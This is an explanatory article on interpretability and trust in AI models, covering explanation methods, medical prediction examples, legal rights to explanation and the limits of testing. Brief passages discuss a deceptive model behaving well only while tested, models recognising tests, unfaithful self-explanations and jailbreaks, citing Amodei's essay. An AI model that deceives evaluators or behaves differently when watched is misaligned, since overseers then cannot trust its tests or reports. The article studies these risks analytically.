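# Interpretability and trust in AI: the difference between fluent and diagnostic explanations

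## How AI models come to be opaque, and the kinds of explanation on offer

Interpretability research tries to find out how an AI model produces its behaviour, either by studying its internals or by building it so that people can follow how it works. The field exists because the most capable AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data. The people who build a neural network can see its inputs and outputs, but they usually cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Such a model is called opaque. Many researchers think that an opaque model cannot deserve trust in anything important, while others think that thorough testing and a long record of good performance can be enough. AI systems now also come with several quite different kinds of explanation for their behaviour, and much of the disagreement is about what those explanations are worth.

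### How training produces an opaque model

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers go in (the pixels of an image, a sentence converted into numbers, the measurements in a patient's record) and numbers come out, such as a probability of heart disease. In between sit layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function g, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

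a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights w and the constant b are parameters, which stay the same for every patient once training is over. The result a is an activation, which differs from patient to patient. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, up to the output.

A training program, not a person, sets the network's parameters, which start out as random numbers. The program gives the network an example with a known answer, such as the record of a patient with a confirmed diagnosis, and measures the error in its output. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error, moves every parameter a small step in the better direction, and goes on to more examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in the same way from text, at first by predicting the next word. The largest networks have many billions of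 parameters.

Designers choose the data, the architecture and the measure of error, and the training procedure determines the rest. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that people design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Training rewards low error but does not reward parameters that a person could follow.

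Unlike an AI model, ordinary software has features that a programmer wrote in. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. If the tip goes missing, an engineer can look for the line of code at fault. According to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, software engineers turn a design into source code, which people can read, and then into a compiled program, which only machines can use, whereas training goes straight from the goal to the parameters without any source code in between. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) extends the comparison, likening the parameters to the compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs.

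The network's developers can print out every parameter, and every activation behind a given answer, but they lack a translation of these numbers into terms people understand. Labelling the neurons one at a time doesn't reliably provide one because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Developers also can't try every possible input. A patient record with only 11 entries, each taking ten possible values, allows a hundred billion different combinations, and there are far more possible paragraphs of text.

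### Four explanations of a heart disease prediction

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts from a patient's record whether the patient has heart disease. Researchers often use this task because the data are public and the entries are meaningful to doctors. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 1,189 records from five hospital systems and 11 entries per patient, including age, sex, cholesterol, type of chest pain and "ST slope", a feature of the heart's electrical trace. If a doctor asks why the model made a particular prediction, the kind of answer available depends on the kind of model.

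#### The model's own account

If the model is a language model, the doctor can ask it to explain its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned heart disease records into short descriptions (a man between 40 and 50, non-anginal chest pain, a flat ST segment, normal cholesterol) and had language models give a verdict and an explanation. A model's description of its own answer, action or state is called a self-explanation. It takes little effort to produce and is easy to read, and the model can answer follow-up questions about it.

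A model's explanation of its own prediction is also output from the same opaque model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that the process which generates the prediction also generates the explanation, with no access to information about how the prediction came about. Mayne and colleagues are more hopeful, and their experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They also show how an explanation can fail, using the example of two patients who differ only in age. If the model's prediction differs between the two, then age made the difference, and an explanation that never mentions age has left out something that mattered. Such an explanation may still be plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not correctly report what produced the output.

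Many language models now also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits such "reasoning systems" with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. For the heart patient, the model might go through the risk factors one by one before giving its verdict. The advantage of a chain of thought over an explanation written afterwards is that it can influence the verdict, because a language model produces each word on the basis of the words already there. However, it may leave out other things that influenced the verdict. OpenAI finds chains of thought informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but regards relying fully on them as "a brittle strategy".

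#### Scores for the inputs

Most medical prediction models are not language models and cannot be asked anything. For these the usual explanation is a list of scores, one for each entry in the record. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and divides up the difference between that average and the prediction for this patient:

prediction = average prediction + score for age + score for cholesterol + …

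If the average risk is 10% and this patient's is 15%, the scores might be +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. SHAP calculates the age score by comparing predictions made with the patient's real age to predictions made with other people's ages, repeating the comparison for different combinations of the remaining entries, and taking a weighted average.

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied SHAP to a random forest, a model that pools the results of many decision trees. For a randomly chosen "Patient 22", the scores added up to −0.19, a predicted risk about 19 percentage points below average. The type of chest pain lowered the prediction most (−0.15), while the ST slope raised it (+0.14). They then explained the same prediction with LIME, which generates many slightly altered copies of the patient, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple formula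 to the results. In LIME's explanation, the ST slope also raised the predicted risk (+0.19), but the type of chest pain contributed only −0.02, and the absence of chest pain during exercise lowered the risk most (−0.13). A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would not know that the other differed. The two methods define a contribution differently, and LIME's scores can also change depending on which altered copies it generates.

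Even a single chart is easy to misread. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age, while patients of 53 score about zero. The doctor cannot conclude from these scores that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older. The researchers show a case in which age scores rise with age across similar patients, but the prediction for this patient falls when only age goes up. This can happen because changing the age can also change the scores of other entries, such as exercise-induced chest pain, which the age chart leaves out. The doctor's conclusion would be safe if the model were additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of one entry each. Günther and colleagues consider that unrealistic for models in practice,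 although some come close to it within a group of similar patients. They want providers to state alongside each explanation which readings it supports.

#### A model simple enough to read

The hospital could avoid the problem by using a model that people can read directly. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate this with RuleFit, a method that learns a set of if-then rules from the data and gives each one a weight. One rule might add 1.2 to the risk score of any patient over 60 with no chest pain symptoms and a flat ST slope. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. The explanation is accurate because it consists of the same rules that produce the prediction. The researchers recommend such models as the first choice when the stakes are high, but warn that simple models may miss complicated interactions and that rules with opposing effects can apply to the same patient.

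How readable such a model is depends heavily on its size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a strict standard under which a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A rule list with thousands of entries or a very deep decision tree fails that test, while a small neural network might do better than either. Lipton adds that a weight can be easy to read and still mislead. The weight that connects vaccination with the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age or weak immunity. For many purposes, no readable model is available. For example, nobody knows how to reproduce the abilities of a modern language model with a list of rules that a person could read.

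#### An account of the internal computation

The remaining option is to look inside the opaque model and work out what it computes, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) attempts part of this on a network that reads a patient's record as a series of coded events (test results, drugs, diagnoses) and predicts what comes next. The network has 14.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At each layer, its state is a list of 384 activations. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that list as a combination of 16 "features" chosen from 3,072, hoping that the features would mean something to a clinician.

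At the input, nearly half the autoencoder's features responded to only one code. Six layers on, a typical feature responded to about 30. One such feature responded most often to high troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and also to a raised white cell count. It predicted death better than any other single feature. No one had programmed the network to group these findings. But when the researchers trained the autoencoder from different random starting points, only 21% of the features recurred, and they advise treating any individual feature as an illustration.

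A feature is only a part, and a full account would have to show how the parts produce the answer. A complete example has to come from something much simpler than medicine. OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same type. The researchers found the handful of connections that handle this. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers its type. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type past the text in between to the end, where the model predicts the matching mark. These connections still completed the task when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted just these connections. Large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

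### Interpretability, transparency and explainability

Researchers use the same three words for different things. In 2016, Lipton complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and proposed a division between transparency and post-hoc explanations that later authors often start from. Transparency concerns how the model works, and can apply to the whole model, its individual parts or the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanations convey something useful about a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Of the explanations available to the heart doctor, the set of rules falls under transparency, while the input scores and the self-explanation are post-hoc.

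The word "transparency" has since taken on other meanings. In *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) it means disclosure, of a model's parameters among other things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses it for a property of a whole system and its governance. The paper partly credits Lipton for this usage, which is odd because Lipton uses the word for the model's mechanism. The European Union's AI Act combines disclosure with understanding. Günther and colleagues explain that Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

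"Interpretability" is hardly more settled. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 took it to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. *Tracing the Data Trail* ties it to models that people can reason about without extra tools. That definition seems to exclude the sparse autoencoder work, which its practitioners call mechanistic interpretability. Some authors use "explainability" as a synonym, while others reserve it for the reasons behind a single prediction. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent.

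The distinction that matters most for trust is between interpretability and transparency. Interpretability is finding out how a model produces its behaviour. Transparency is making a system's design, data, test results and decisions available. A company could make a clinical model transparent by publishing all 14.5 million of its parameters and every record it learned from, and still nobody, including the company, might know why the model flagged a particular patient. A company could also understand its model rather well and publish nothing. Explainability is the loosest of the three terms and covers any method that yields an explanation, whether or not the explanation draws on the model's actual workings.

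That looseness matters to the doctor because things produced in very different ways are all called explanations. One heart disease model comes with a well-written paragraph, another with a chart of scores, and another with a page of rules. Another may one day come with a diagram of its internal computation. The doctor needs to know which of these explanations gives a reason to trust the system with the next patient.

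## What deserved trust is, and what transparency adds to it

A doctor can trust a model or rely on it without the model being trustworthy. Trust is the doctor's attitude toward the model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model itself, so a doctor can trust a bad model or ignore a good one. Relying on a model means counting on it and acting accordingly, which a doctor short of time may do without much trust.

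In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by arguing that trust involves counting on someone's good will, which is why it can end in betrayal. Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will.

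By that standard nobody can strictly trust a heart disease model, because it has no will, good or bad. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, agrees and treats AI as a tool. We judge whether to trust a person by their ability, predictability, benevolence and integrity, but only the first two make sense for a tool. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" because people do attribute intentions to AI systems, rightly or wrongly. The dispute is partly verbal, since on either view people need to know whether the model will do what they count on it to do. But Shen's version makes it easier to distinguish the model from the people behind it. A hospital that buys a model relies on the model and trusts the seller, whose interests may conflict with its own. The model can be good without the seller being honest, and vice versa.

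Another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, whose BBC Reith Lectures were published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), thinks people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more. To do this, they need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable, and they need to know what they are trusting that person to do. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a primary school teacher whom one might trust to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

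### Trust in a specified behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues include that last point in their definition of trust. A person trusts a model to do something if the person believes the model can do it and accepts the risk that it may fail. The contract, their term for what the model is trusted to do, might be a correct diagnosis, equal treatment of men and women, or the protection of patients' data, and a model can be trustworthy for one of these and not for another. The contract also includes the setting, because a model that does well on patients like those in its training data may do badly on patients with unusual records. By this definition, a user with nothing to lose is not trusting the model, so researchers who ask volunteers whether they trust a model's answers to trivial questions are not measuring trust.

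Even trust that a model is "correct" needs a more precise definition. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model is usually right about some groups of people and usually wrong about others. The model is no more accurate than before, but users can now predict when it will be right and can trust it for the groups it usually gets right.

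Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a hospital's doctors trust a model because its screens look professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so the doctors may well be right about the model. But if someone secretly made its predictions worse and left the screens alone, the doctors would trust it just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. The researchers propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing the model's quality, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. Other researchers require only that the level of trust fit the model, whatever the cause. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls such trust appropriate, and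 notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues see two sources of warranted trust. One is the model's reasoning. We think better of a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respectable studies, and we may think better of a model if its reasoning matches our idea of how such decisions should be made. Users must therefore understand the reasoning the model actually used and have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree for a specialised medical problem and still be unable to tell whether it is sensible. But even a modest idea of good reasoning can be enough to find a fault. A user who knows only that the number of commas in a text should make no difference can object to a model that relies on it.

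The other basis for trust is the model's record, as when we trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The record might be results from actual use, scores on a test set, or the verdict of an expert who has examined the model. The user is then trusting the evaluation, so its cases must resemble the ones the model will face, and its measure of success must match the contract. Overall accuracy, for example, is a poor measure of whether a model treats two groups equally. Shen argues that a record can be enough without any insight into the model's reasoning, though this is much disputed.

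The causal definition has trouble with one kind of case. Suppose a hospital runs a large and careful trial, the model does well, and by bad luck the trial misses a serious fault. The model is not trustworthy, so trust in it cannot be warranted, yet the hospital had every reason to trust it. A standard based on evidence handles this better: trust is deserved if it rests on good evidence that the system will behave as expected in the conditions of use. It may sound odd that a faulty model can deserve trust until someone discovers the fault, but people can only go by the evidence they have. Shen's formula for trustworthiness has the same shape:

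P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Deserved trust is the probability that the model will do what the user needs, given everything the user knows about how it behaves. New evidence can raise or lower this probability even if the model doesn't change.

### More trust and better-placed trust

The amount of trust is a poor measure of success, as a made-up example shows. A model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Its users can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones and accept 70% of each, so they accept 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

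Now the developers add a persuasive explanation to every answer, and acceptance rises to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. Users accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Suppose the explanations instead exposed some of the model's errors, so that users accepted 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. Users would still accept 72 right answers, but only 8 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
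|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 20% |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 8 | 10% |

Both explanations increased trust, from 70 accepted answers to 90 with the persuasive explanation and 80 with the other. The persuasive explanation did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones, so an accepted answer was just as likely to be wrong as before. It would still have looked better if the developers had only counted acceptances or asked users how much they trusted the model. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

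The persuasive explanation also led users to accept 16 more right answers. Whether that outweighs the 4 more wrong ones depends on what happens to the answers that users reject. Suppose a colleague decides those cases from scratch and gets 60% of them right. With no explanation, the colleague handles 30 cases and gets 18 right, for a total of 74 correct decisions. The persuasive explanation raises the total to 78, and the one that exposes errors raises it to 84. The persuasive explanation helps here only because the model is more accurate than the colleague, and the hospital could have reached 80 by accepting every answer without any explanation. If the colleague is right 90% of the time, the total is 83 with no explanation, 81 with the persuasive one and 90 with the one that exposes errors, so the persuasive explanation does harm.

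The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues propose leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the model deteriorates until it is right in only 50 of 100 cases, while users go on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Those with the persuasive explanation still accept 90 answers. Those with the explanation that exposes errors accept 65 (45 right and 20 wrong) instead of 80, so their trust responds to the model's quality.

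### Disclosure and checking

Users need evidence to place their trust well, but O'Neill argued in the fourth Reith lecture that more disclosure does not necessarily provide it. Public life had become much more open, with no sign that trust had increased. O'Neill held that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and that publishing information ends secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. Publication may even encourage evasion, because people choose their words more guardedly when they know the public will read them. A flood of unsorted information also leaves most readers no better able to judge whom to trust. They need information they can check and some way to question the people who supply it.

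This objection is stronger for AI. Anyone willing to read a politician's expenses can understand them, which is not true of a model's parameters. Even a well-written, hundred-page description of the training data and test results would leave most doctors no better able to judge whether to trust the model.

The usual reply is that disclosure doesn't have to inform everyone directly. If a company publishes its test data, a few specialists can repeat the tests. If it releases the parameters, they can run the model on cases the company never tried, even if they don't understand how it works. Everyone else can rely on what the specialists find. Jacovi and colleagues count such evaluations among the sources of a model's record, and compare the specialist to a teacher who can mark a pupil's work without having a stake in the result. They also concede that users must then decide which experts to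 trust, which is a question about people rather than AI.

O'Neill could accept most of this reply, since checking is what she asked for in the lecture. But the reply makes the value of disclosure depend on whether specialists do the checking. If nobody does, publishing everything gives a company's users little more reason to trust the model than publishing nothing. The specialists also need the right skills and access, must be independent of the company, and must report their findings in terms a hospital can use.

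### The right to the actual reasons

Another argument for explanations doesn't depend on trust. A doctor who uses a model has to decide whether to rely on it, but a person turned down for a loan by a model has no such decision to make, because the bank has already relied on it, perhaps with good reason. Even a model that is right about 99 applicants in 100 is wrong about one, and that applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal in order to challenge it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, makes this case for credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

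For this purpose the applicant needs the actual reasons. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as its reason for refusing a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score and a good income, but the bank could not establish that the income would continue. The journal advised against giving that reason, because the applicant's income was sufficient. An applicant who received it might well send in more payslips to prove the size of the income, which the bank had never doubted.

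#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's highest court has considered what such an explanation must contain. A woman called CK in the court papers wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to provide it, but the firm pleaded trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The score was hard to reconcile with the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

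The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should disclose CK's data, the formula, and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert thought the firm should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosed information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required.

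In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the firm from explaining it. If the firm's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her, it had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

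The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A firm can work this out even for an opaque model by changing an entry and running the model again, and anyone else with access to the model can check the claim the same way. But many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the firm chooses which ones to mention.

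A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. CK may still get an explanation that she can understand but cannot verify, and she then depends on the authority or the court to examine the material behind it. The reply to O'Neill relies on this kind of checking by others, and here the law requires the firm to make it possible.

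The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German firm SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to make the output interpretable to the organisations that use them, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. A bank could receive all of this without its customers learning any of it.

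Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out, that person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers areas such as credit, employment and education, but not critical infrastructure. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an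 analysis of how much it adds to the GDPR.

Article 13 takes effect so late because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the postponement affects Article 86, because that article applies only to high-risk systems but is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 13.

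#### Refusals of credit in the United States

American lenders have to explain much less than the CJEU requires, and their duty is the same whether or not they use AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* lists some inadequate answers, such as a reference to the lender's internal standards or to a failure to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

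In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued a circular applying the duty to AI. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, together with a later one about the standard forms for such notices (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but the main changes concern discrimination and special lending programmes, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The mortgage advice in the ABA Banking Journal, which rests on the duty to give the principal reasons, dates from July 2026, after the amendment.

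That duty is easy to meet when a loan officer made the decision and can say why. A lender with an opaque model first has to find out which factors mattered most, and the available methods can disagree, as SHAP and LIME did about the heart disease prediction. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could therefore, in good faith, give different principal reasons in their letters.

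## Why good test results may not justify trust

The best evidence a hospital or a bank has about a model is usually a test result. The developers run the model on cases with known answers, count the errors and report a score. Many researchers hold that even an excellent score can't justify trust in an opaque model. Their argument comes in several versions, but it can be set out in six premises:

1. An AI system deserves trust only if people have good grounds to expect acceptable behaviour from it in use.
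2. Tests cover only a small part of the conditions of use.
3. Models with different internal mechanisms can pass the same tests and behave differently later.
4. A capable model may recognise a test, and its good behaviour there is then weaker evidence.
5. The model's own account of its behaviour cannot fill the gap that tests leave.
6. Only evidence about the model's mechanism can fill it.

If all six premises are true, nobody should trust an opaque model with anything important. This section tests the first four, because premises 5 and 6 are about explanations and need a different kind of evidence.

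Premise 1 follows from the definition of deserved trust, and hardly anyone disputes it. But it doesn't specify how good the grounds for trust must be, which depends on how much harm a failure would do. Premises 2 to 4 mean that test results are weaker evidence than they look. They may still be strong enough to justify trust in a model that recommends films, but too weak for one that decides who goes to intensive care.

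### Amodei's essay

Amodei's April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability" is the best-known statement of the argument. It attributes many of the risks of generative AI to opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from a model's parameters, so they struggle to rule it out. They can add filters to stop a chatbot from helping with biological weapons, but users have a huge number of ways to trick a model, called jailbreaks, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. Companies also keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because a few mistakes could be very harmful and nobody can set limits on what the model might do.

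Deception is the hardest thing to test for, because a deceptive model would behave well during the test. Amodei compares judging a model's honesty by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you can't rely on it.

Opacity makes the risks hard to confirm as well as to rule out. Amodei concedes that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, and he sympathises both with people who find the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who find them laughable. A model's opacity is therefore a reason to be uncertain about it, but not evidence that it is dangerous.

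The essay's remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and openings for jailbreaks. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked. Anthropic had already tried a small version of this, in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

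Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about a full "MRI" of a model, but he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer.

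Amodei's claim is weaker than premise 6. He treats interpretability as a matter of degree, where every advance helps, and wants it used alongside other methods. He also acknowledges that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that will pay for explanations. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the premises need support from other sources.

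### How much a sample can show

Premise 2 is true, since even the short heart disease record allowed far more combinations than anyone could test. The obvious objection is that every engineering test covers only a sample of cases. Car makers crash-test a few cars and sell the rest. Drug trials include a small share of the eventual patients, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work.

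The statistics support this reply. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of the cases it meets in use, and a hospital tests it on n cases drawn at random from those it will meet. The probability that the model passes every one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand and n is 3,000, this comes to about 5%. A hospital that sees no failures in 3,000 random cases can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs or on the mechanism, so premise 2 alone gives little reason to distrust good test results.

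Testing gives less assurance about rare disasters. To show by the same calculation that failures are rarer than one in a million, the hospital would need about three million cases without a failure. A chatbot company with a hundred million conversations a day could pass that test and still have up to a hundred failures a day.

Test cases must also resemble those in actual use, and for language models they often don't. People who want to misuse a chatbot search for its failures, so a prompt that would almost never turn up in a random sample can become common once someone posts it online. Developers also rely heavily on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), many of which are public. Barez and colleagues report that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score.

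Engineers in other fields can often predict results in conditions they haven't tested. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, so a single test covers every lighter load. Neural networks come with few such guarantees, and a network that succeeds on a hard case may still fail on an easier one. Drug trials are a better comparison, because they can justify the use of a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But regulators approve the drug only for particular groups of patients and keep monitoring it for side effects afterwards.

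### The pneumonia models

Premise 3 is a bigger problem for testing because it applies even when the sample is large and fair. Barez and colleagues describe two models that behave identically but compute their outputs in radically different ways. This difference is dangerous when the models agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others. It would be harmless if they gave the same output for every possible input, since they would then treat every patient alike.

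The standard example comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount. The project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of data they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each entry in the record a single weight. (The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.)

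The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but they noticed that one of its rules assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than to other patients. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

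The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma entry and training again. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, even though it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

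Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so treating asthma as protective improved a model's score. A test set ten times as large would have had the same flaw. The score measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital needed to know which patients would be safe without that care. Finding that out directly would have required withholding care from patients at random, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical.

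Two decades later, they returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 entries for each. They used a type of model called a GA²M, which adds up a separate score for each entry and for a few pairs of entries:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, breathing rate) + …

Each f is a curve or a coloured map that a doctor can look at. The researchers compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

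| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM (single entries only) | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M (with pairs) | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable GA²M did about as well as the best opaque model on both problems. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they were level with the GA²M too. For records of this kind, the hospital would have lost almost nothing by insisting on a model it could read. The same may not be true of images or text.

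The GA²M contained the asthma pattern again. It also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method hadn't produced rules about them.

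So the fear of further hidden problems seems to have been justified, though nobody looked inside the neural network to confirm it. The readable models revealed a misleading pattern in the data, which doctors recognised as misleading because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. The case is good evidence that a model can score well while relying on a dangerous mechanism. It is weaker evidence that finding such a mechanism requires looking inside the model, because once the pattern was known, anyone could have tested the neural network for the same fault by changing the asthma entry and running it again.

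### Shortcuts in medical images

Researchers call a pattern like this a shortcut. A model that relies on one gets the right answers on the test for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Images contain many more shortcuts than patient records do, and people may not notice them.

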